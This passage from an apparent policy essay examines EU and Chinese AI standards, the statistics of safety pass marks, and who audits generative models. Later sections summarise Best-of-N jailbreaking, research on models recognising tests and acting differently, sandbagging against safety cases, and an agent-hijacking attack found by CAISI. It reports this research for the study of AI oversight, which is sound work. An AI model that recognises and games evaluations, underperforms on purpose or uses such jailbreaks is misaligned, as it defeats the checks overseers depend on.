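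Regulation 2026/1744, the AI part of the package, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble attributes the postponement partly to the late standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again, unless lawmakers intervene a second time.

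Some systems will escape the rules for much longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its provider significantly changes the design afterwards. A company could launch recruitment software in November 2027 and never have to meet the high-risk requirements, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because AI providers update their products often, but it still favors those who launch early.

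Lawmakers did not strictly need to wait for standards. Under the EU's approach to product law, the essential requirements should be precise enough for companies and authorities to apply without them. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act allows as a substitute for standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The postponement suggests that lawmakers doubted companies and authorities could apply phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" without a standard.

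This is a serious difficulty for Galibert and Ribeiro's argument. The EU postponed the checks on high-risk systems, and nothing obliged developers to slow down in the meantime. The Commission was trying to speed up the use of AI. On 30 November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, received a plan for European industry and said that innovation must reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months", according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). One of the plan's four conditions was the certification of AI models. A standard for certifying them would take more than three years if it were developed at the pace of EN 18286.

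The Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie many products, have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Omnibus also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For generative AI, the parts of the Act that took effect on time are those that did not depend on harmonised standards.

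### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Neither of the Commission's requests covers general-purpose models. The 2025 request lists the duties in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which all concern high-risk systems. The Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test a voluntary Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A chatbot may still have to meet the high-risk rules if a company sells it for a purpose such as recruitment, but the underlying model has no harmonised standard of its own.

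In January 2025 Hallensleben could not name a JTC 21 project specific to generative AI. Neither the draft request nor the draft Act at the time it was written mentioned the subject, and the committee was occupied with existing work. He also thought the technology was changing too fast to standardise, since committees usually start once research has settled. And the people who know most about generative models work for companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were too busy competing to lend engineers to a committee.

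Supporters of product checks should worry that if competition keeps experts away from standards work, standards will lag furthest behind where development is fastest. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would in theory have addressed this, because companies would have stopped training larger models and spent the time writing safety protocols.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the AI Act, led the drafting of the Code of Practice itself and had one year to produce it, with help from companies, researchers and civil society. The Code appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, who undertake to assess severe risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable, using criteria they set out and justify themselves. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider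 may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

The Code is a stopgap, available by the time the duties began, when the standards were not yet ready. It gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission explains in its guide to AI standards. A provider that refuses to sign the Code must show compliance by other means.

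The Code also has fewer outside checks. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission does not draft the standards it reviews. The Commission organised the drafting of the Code and then endorsed the result. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into whether the Code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act were consistent. Her questions included how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code "general validity" across the EU by a formal legal act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

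That inquiry also covered energy reporting. In October, when she closed what appears to be the same case, Anjinho encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### Can a standard decide what is acceptable?

Critics argue that the AI Act hands political decisions to engineers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to help minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's office concluded that the two bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems, in a notice reproduced in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

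Accuracy looks like the most technical of the Act's requirements, so it is a good test of this objection. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 200 people in a population of 100,000 have the disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is also 99.8% accurate, but it detects none of the cases.

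Two real detectors can be compared using invented figures. The first misses 20 of the 200 cancers and gives false alarms to 4,990 healthy people. The second misses only two cancers but gives false alarms to 19,960. The first gives the correct answer 95% of the time, and the second 80%. Yet the second finds 18 more cancers, while raising almost 15,000 more false alarms. No measurement can show whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on how much a missed cancer matters compared with a needless biopsy.

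Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices that developers make: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough. They expect the harmonised standard to describe a procedure for making these choices but leave the answers to the provider, with authorities checking them later. The researchers write that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

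Every safety standard contains value judgements, including the one for toys, as defenders of the system can point out. But toy committees had long experience of how children choke, and they were setting a limit for one kind of harm. Lawmakers also set some of the hardest limits themselves, such as the one for lead in paint, and left only the method of measurement to the standard.

Lawmakers and standards committees could divide the work in the same way for AI. Lawmakers set the limit themselves when they banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They could also set error limits for particular uses, such as detecting melanoma. They have not done so, and the Commission's checklist makes it difficult for a committee to do it for them. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law, which a committee might well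 be doing if it put a number on "appropriate".

A procedural standard would still be useful. Providers of high-risk systems must list the measures they used, justify them, and state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. The maker of the first detector would have to explain in writing why 20 missed cancers were acceptable, and an authority could disagree. But the objection is right about thresholds, and they matter most when comparing product checks with a pause, because without one an assessor cannot fail a product.

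### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working papers public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission had some good answers. A survey that began in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The convenor of the working group responsible for EN 18286 comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, and a trade union representative leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. The EU also funds some of this participation, giving the consumer organisation ANEC an average of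 €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 across all fields of standardisation.

But outsiders cannot verify the survey, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics on who takes part, and the membership list available to it shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" is also a loose category that could include consultants with industrial clients, and these are the people whose interests the campaigners wanted to know about.

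Even an accurate count would not measure influence. Hallensleben wrote that large companies can employ full-time standards experts, while academics and campaigners fit the work around other duties and may struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts also know the procedures better and can more easily advance their employers' agenda. As chair of the committee, he had good reason to defend its legitimacy, so his account carries more weight than the same complaint from a campaign group. The October 2025 measures probably made the imbalance worse, since a small group of already active people will tend to consist of those with the most time.

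The Commission also argued that standards need industry's expertise. If JTC 21 had the conflict-of-interest rules of the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part. That is a good argument against excluding companies, but it does not apply to the complaint's milder request that experts disclose their employers, which would exclude nobody. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had defended the process by pointing to a code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of every meeting. Under the same code, they are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

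The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has already cited, and argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their documents. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho replied that the court had taken no position on papers from the drafting process, and asked for a meeting to discuss them.

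On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). EN 18286 had by then been in force for six weeks. An ombudsman's requests do not bind the Commission. In October the Commission had proposed a reform of standard-setting that would add transparency duties and free access to harmonised standards, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

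## Testing a generative model against a pass mark

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed kinds of unsafe content. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The European standards for AI do not yet include a pass mark.

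China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and a draft national standard that May. The final version took effect on 1 November 2025, less than two years after the technical document, or about half the time EN 18286 took. Hallensleben found some companies too busy for the European committee, but Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, and so helped choose the pass mark for their own models.

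### From a requirement to a score

An assessor first needs a property to measure. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). The standard breaks these requirements down into 31 risks. Eight concern political and public order, such as inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or obscenity, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

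A model can pass without anyone having tested it for the dangers that prompted the 2023 open letter. The list does not mention help with biological weapons, breaking into computers or a model escaping its operator's control, though its catch-all entry for illegal content might cover some of this. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building another safety benchmark in July 2026 to deal with data leaks and invented facts.

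Even a familiar property needs a precise definition before anyone can test it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which disturbances, for a system to count as robust. A video filter for children should let through nothing harmful, even if it blocks some harmless films. A shop's theft detector can acceptably raise many false alarms if it catches most thieves. An assessor who gave both systems the same test would measure the wrong thing for at least one of them.

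The next step is to write the questions. Under the Chinese standard, the main question bank must contain at least 2,000, covering every language and medium the service supports. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and health. Without the second bank, a model could do well by refusing everything.

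The assessor then draws questions at random, collects the model's answers and scores them. People check one sample, and software using keywords or classification models checks another. The provider must prepare written criteria for recognising each risk. The main samples and pass marks are:

| Object of the test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium | 96% acceptable |
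| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A pass mark that allows one bad answer in ten is less lax than it looks, because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes unsafe text. The questions also concentrate on sensitive subjects, which most users rarely raise. The failure rate should therefore be lower in ordinary use than in the test, though the test cannot measure how much lower.

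People had to agree on the 90% figure, just as they did on the 90 newtons for a toy's wheel. Machine learning research offers little help in choosing it because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, researchers mostly evaluate models by comparing them with one another. The top-ranked model may still be too unreliable for a hospital.

### Filing before launch

GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, but it matters in practice because it supports a filing procedure for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. The law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI law, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), shows that China had already used this criterion in its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

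Providers apply through their local internet regulator, and successful services enter a national register. Applications that only call a registered model follow a simpler local procedure. Once a service is online, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Apple also had to file. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, completed the procedure on 8 July 2026, and by late September the network permits for several Chinese iPhones listed the filing number, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports. In mid-October the features had still not launched in China, two years after American users received them. The filing may explain only part of the delay, because Apple also arranged to use Alibaba's models in China.

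The register has grown quickly. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the 2024 totals.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

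ABC Color cautions that the Chinese figures are not counts of models or companies. The regulator's notice also omits the number of rejected or abandoned applications, so the totals cannot show how hard the check is to pass. They do show that a compulsory check before launch can handle hundreds of services a year. Critics who expect product checks to stop the industry have to explain that, though an easy check could be the explanation.

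### Evidence of the regime's effects

Enforcement records suggest that many products bypass the procedure. A 2025 campaign targeted models that had not filed, and by June platforms in Shanghai alone had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Local penalties were mostly for unsafe content and missing filings. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's AI monthly for July 2026.

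That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the registers in October. The comparison is rough, because the campaign's total may include small agents and breaches unrelated to filing. Still, the procedure evidently doesn't stop every unapproved product from reaching the public. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) questions how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

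Researchers put more than 100 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in a PNAS Nexus study, according to Digi24's *Până unde merge cenzura în China*. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was 22%, while the foreign models stayed at or below 10%. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of only 8%, so accuracy varied among the Chinese models.

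The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha competes with these companies, and what counts as balanced is open to dispute.

Neither study isolates the effect of the standard. The PNAS Nexus researchers warn that the models may also reflect the culture and language of their training data. But the pattern fits a test that rewards refusing some political questions. Whether a model passes also depends on which property is tested, since a Chinese assessor may accept an evasive answer about a democracy activist that the researchers count as a failure.

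### What a score of 900 out of 1,000 proves

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, exactly the Chinese pass mark. Another thousand questions would probably produce a slightly different score. If the questions are a random sample of those the model will face, the usual 95% interval for its true rate of acceptable answers is:

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.9 ± 0.019

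The 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 92%. If assessors repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would include the true rate. The score is therefore compatible with a model that meets the requirement and with one that misses it by nearly two percentage points. With only 300 questions, as in the refusal tests, a score of 95% gives a wider interval of about 92% to 97%.

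A borderline model can pass or fail by luck:

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The Chinese standard reduces the risk of a lucky pass by requiring the model to reach 90% in both the human and the software check. If the two samples are independent and both methods score accurately, a model with a true rate of 89% has about a 3% chance of passing both. However, a provider that tests privately can draw new questions and try again. After 20 attempts, the chance that the model has passed both checks in at least one of them exceeds 40%. To be meaningful, a certificate would also have to report the failed attempts.

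Assessors can also raise the pass mark to allow for uncertainty. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, they would have to require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. Metrologists call the margin of 16 extra answers a guard band. It protects users but disadvantages providers, because a model with a true rate of 91% would fail almost three times out of four. Asking more questions reduces the risk of both passing a model that falls short of 90% and failing one that meets it.

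A pooled score can also hide a weakness concentrated in a few risks. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern terrorism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail every question on terrorism and on three other risks with 50 questions each, answer everything else acceptably, and still score around 900. If a risk has only 20 questions in the bank, the draw will include about ten of them, and even if the model answers all ten acceptably, the result is compatible with a failure rate of 26%. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would fix this but would need much larger samples.

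### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures, such as giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent, are serious enough that even one in a thousand is too many. Suppose the model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so assessors can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

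A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in ten million uses. The true number might be zero, but the test does not rule out 30,000.

Assessors would need about three million trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total. A person scoring one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 working years, to check three million. Software is faster, but someone has to show that it misses hardly any dangerous answers. Even a model that met the limit could produce ten dangerous answers in ten million uses.

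These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and test banks often meet neither condition. If an author writes 100 questions and makes ten variations of each, a model will tend to pass all ten or fail all ten. In the extreme case, the 1,000 questions provide no more information than 100, and the interval around a score of 90% widens to between 84% and 96%.

Real use also differs from a bank of test questions. Users mix languages, paste in long documents and return to a subject after an hour of conversation. An assessor could sample records of actual use, with suitable privacy protection, but a new service has no such records before launch.

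Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for questions the model fails on. If each variation of a forbidden request had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried a thousand variations would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues repeatedly altered the spelling and capitalization of forbidden requests and, with up to 10,000 variations per request, obtained harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year. Later models may resist this attack, but an average over randomly chosen questions still gives no limit on what a persistent attacker can find.

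### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a kettle

A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, as BCS points out, and this affects every choice in a test. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the intended use, the data and the type of model determine which disturbances matter, and so which tests and thresholds to use. They therefore propose general standards with more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to. For a chatbot with no stated field, an assessor can either test a few uses and draw no conclusions about the rest, or test everything superficially.

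A chatbot's answers also vary, because the system usually chooses each word partly at random. If it answers a question dangerously once in 20 attempts, a test that asks the question once will miss the danger 95% of the time. Asking ten times still misses it 60% of the time. Assessors can switch off the random choice to make results repeatable, but then they are testing a setting that customers may not use.

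The product may also change soon after the test. The Chinese standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their in-house assessment after important updates, but the clause does not define an important update, which leaves providers considerable discretion. A small change to the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation may alter its answers more than a new version would.

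Connecting a model to tools creates a different testing problem. A model that only answers questions can give bad advice, but one connected to an email account can also send that advice to a thousand customers. The Chinese answer test scores the content a model generates. An assessor of a model with tools would also have to check what it did, in what order, and with whose permission. The number of possible sequences of actions grows with every tool, and the customer may add tools the provider has never seen.

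Test questions can also leak. Once a question is on the internet, it may end up in the training data, and a later model can then score well on it without having improved on similar questions. Updating the Chinese question banks monthly helps, but the same standard suggests that providers optimise models with a bank of risky questions and then test them again. This is a sensible way to correct known faults, though the score becomes misleading if the final test uses the same questions. An assessor would need to keep a bank of questions secret from the provider, and even those stop being secret once the assessor sends them to a model on the provider's computers.

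Finally, people disagree about what counts as an acceptable answer. Two assessors may well differ on whether a joke discriminates by age or whether a sentence harms the national image. Small scoring errors matter near the pass mark. If assessors overlook one in ten unacceptable answers and make no other mistakes, a model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will score 90.1%. Assessors should therefore report how often they disagreed, as well as the score.

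### Models that recognise a test

More questions will not help if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The best-known example from another industry is Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in September 2015 of cheating in emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars recognised the standard laboratory test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and running time. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

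Language models can also pick up signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked several models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers asked about testing directly, the result doesn't show how often models make this distinction unprompted.

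Developers have also measured how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The American company Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It reported that the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising artificial situations. In some tests this made bad behaviour more common, which suggests that earlier good results had depended partly on the model's suspicion.

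OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a similar problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and experiments that changed its written reasoning showed that awareness of a test made covert actions less likely. The training may well have worked, but if part of the drop came from better recognition of tests, the drop overstates the training's effect in ordinary use.

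By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to obstruct outside assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that in Apollo Research's preliminary tests, the model often said it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend, without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. The equivalent in product certification would be a laboratory returning a product without a result because it could not tell whether the product was running normally during the test.

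Volkswagen is an imperfect comparison, because its engineers wrote software to defeat a particular test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. A model that suspects a test is also not necessarily cheating, since it may behave the same way when it suspects nothing. The percentages do not measure the rate of concealed danger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility of a test in a real conversation.

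The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because investigators could eventually find Volkswagen's instructions in the cars' software, but nobody can read a neural network's billions of numerical values in the same way. Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the gap in emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. AI assessors can likewise make tests more realistic, for example by building them from actual conversations. But a model capable of planning could still wait for a situation that no assessor would risk staging, such as having access to a real power grid.

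### Evidence beyond the score

Those who favour product checks can reply that engineers require a safety case, as well as random testing, to certify a nuclear reactor or an aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI developer might write one. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

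A safety case can make up for the limits of statistical testing. A developer that can show its model lacks the knowledge to help anyone build a nerve agent does not need to observe three million refusals. Assessors would give the model the best available tools and help from chemists, and it would still have to fail at the task. But as models improve, fewer developers can make this argument honestly. The argument also does not hold if the model deliberately does badly in the test, or if someone later finds a better way to draw out its abilities. The remaining arguments depend more on judgement, so two competent reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same safety case.

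Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. For example, in an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic changed the model's internal state and observed the effect. But a researcher who suppresses one pattern may miss another with the same function, or alter the model's behaviour in unrelated ways. Before using such a method for certification, assessors would need to know how often it overlooks concealed behaviour. No agreed standard yet provides that error rate, so interpretability can support a verdict only alongside the test.

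Monitoring real use provides much larger samples than a laboratory can. The Chinese standard requires providers to monitor inputs continuously and to have staff who follow complaints and improve the service. Under a 2025 guide described by Mondaq, providers must alert the authorities at once about certain more serious incidents, for instance when five occur within 24 hours or one affects more than 10,000 users. Monitoring also addresses the problem of unfamiliar questions, since the records come from the people who use the service.

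Finding rare failures in those records is still difficult. Suppose ten answers in ten million are dangerous and a detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and staff must find the ten real cases among them. Monitoring also detects harm after it has begun, which is acceptable for a rude answer but not for an irreversible attack.

The most practical response is to certify a narrower claim. An assessor could state with 95% confidence that version 4.2 of a bank's chatbot, with no access to payments, correctly answers at least 97% of a defined set of questions about mortgages. The certificate would lapse when the bank changed the model or added tools. A customer could use this information and a second laboratory could check it. But the certificate would not show that the underlying model was safe for other purposes, so it could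 not settle whether a company should train a more powerful one.

### What the assessors have assessed

A published self-certification shows how much work even a narrow claim requires. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) examined the software that recognises emotions in faces for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They used an assessment catalogue, in effect a detailed questionnaire, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

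The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it. They treated the new version as equivalent but acknowledged that it might behave differently in unusual cases. In their first assessment, they found too little information about race and age in the data to check whether the system was fair. They changed the datasets, improved the model and assessed it again. Technical tests also showed inconsistent performance and gaps in the testing procedures. The improved version was more accurate and met the criteria they examined.

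Those criteria covered reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The researchers did not have time to assess other dimensions with a similar level of risk. They also built, improved and graded the system themselves, so the study provides no independent confirmation. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the catalogue was useful for development but could not prove compliance with the AI Act. Their system was much easier to assess than a chatbot because it had one purpose and they could inspect its training data and change its design. The result supports using structured checks to improve products, but it offers little support for certifying a general-purpose model, because an outside assessor would usually be unable to see the training data or rebuild the model.

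LNE's record is longer but also has limited relevance to generative AI. Besides the medical, military and vehicle systems already mentioned, its 1,000 assessments include products for the food industry and automated factories. Galibert and Ribeiro name no generative system among them and give no sample sizes, error rates or pass marks. They also describe LEIA, a set of laboratories that LNE was setting up to test AI software and physical devices, and three European projects to develop common test methods with more than 50 partners. LNE probably knows how to test a vegetable-sorting robot well on a representative sample of vegetables, but to test ChatGPT in the same way, it would first have to decide what counts as a representative sample of conversations.

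## Who does the checking

A good test is of little use if the people running it depend on the provider, lack access to the evidence or cannot publish a bad result. Four kinds of assessor could check a generative model: the provider, a private auditor under contract, a body that the state licenses or supervises, and a government institute.

| Assessor | Access | Who pays | What it may publish | Can it block a release? |
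|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Everything | The provider | Whatever it chooses, beyond what the law requires | Yes, but managers can overrule the safety staff |
| A private auditor | What the contract allows | Usually the provider | What the contract allows, often after redactions or approval | No |
| A licensed or supervised body | What the law grants | Usually the provider | A report to the authority, often with a shorter public version | Yes, if the law requires its certificate; otherwise it can only alert the authority |
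| A government institute | In the US and Britain, what companies agree to share | Taxpayers | Selected findings, without company secrets | Not in the US or Britain |

The provider knows its model best, but it also loses the most money if the model is held back. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. OpenAI defines their task as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them.

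A private auditor's freedom depends on its contract. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication (METR, 2026).

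METR had more freedom with Anthropic. For a review in 2025, the company gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording. So an outsider can publish an unwelcome verdict, though METR could not make Anthropic change anything. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for such work, but companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model.

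A notified body can keep a medical device off the market by refusing a certificate, but the manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. A later section explains where the AI Act uses notified bodies.

Government institutes need the provider's cooperation but not its money. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites.

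That is a better result than most paperwork audits could produce, but CAISI's legal position is weak. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, although a draft bill of June 2026 would do so and provide $100 million a year. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a bill from August that would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research is now done by AI, though taking part would remain voluntary. China's internet regulator, by contrast, can keep a service offline until the service has completed the filing procedure.

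### Breast implants, aircraft and hiring software

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, assessed PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. They never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

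The procedure resembled module H. The court held that TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A patient had argued that the delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they test a model on the provider's computers, because they cannot easily tell whether customers will get the same version.

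The EU responded by having national authorities and the Commission jointly examine notified bodies before designating them, starting in 2013. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must also make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples. Fewer organisations qualified under the stricter rules, and in 2023 lawmakers postponed the deadlines for existing devices, partly because notified bodies could not handle the work. Stricter supervision of AI auditors could cause a similar shortage, and there are far fewer of them to begin with.

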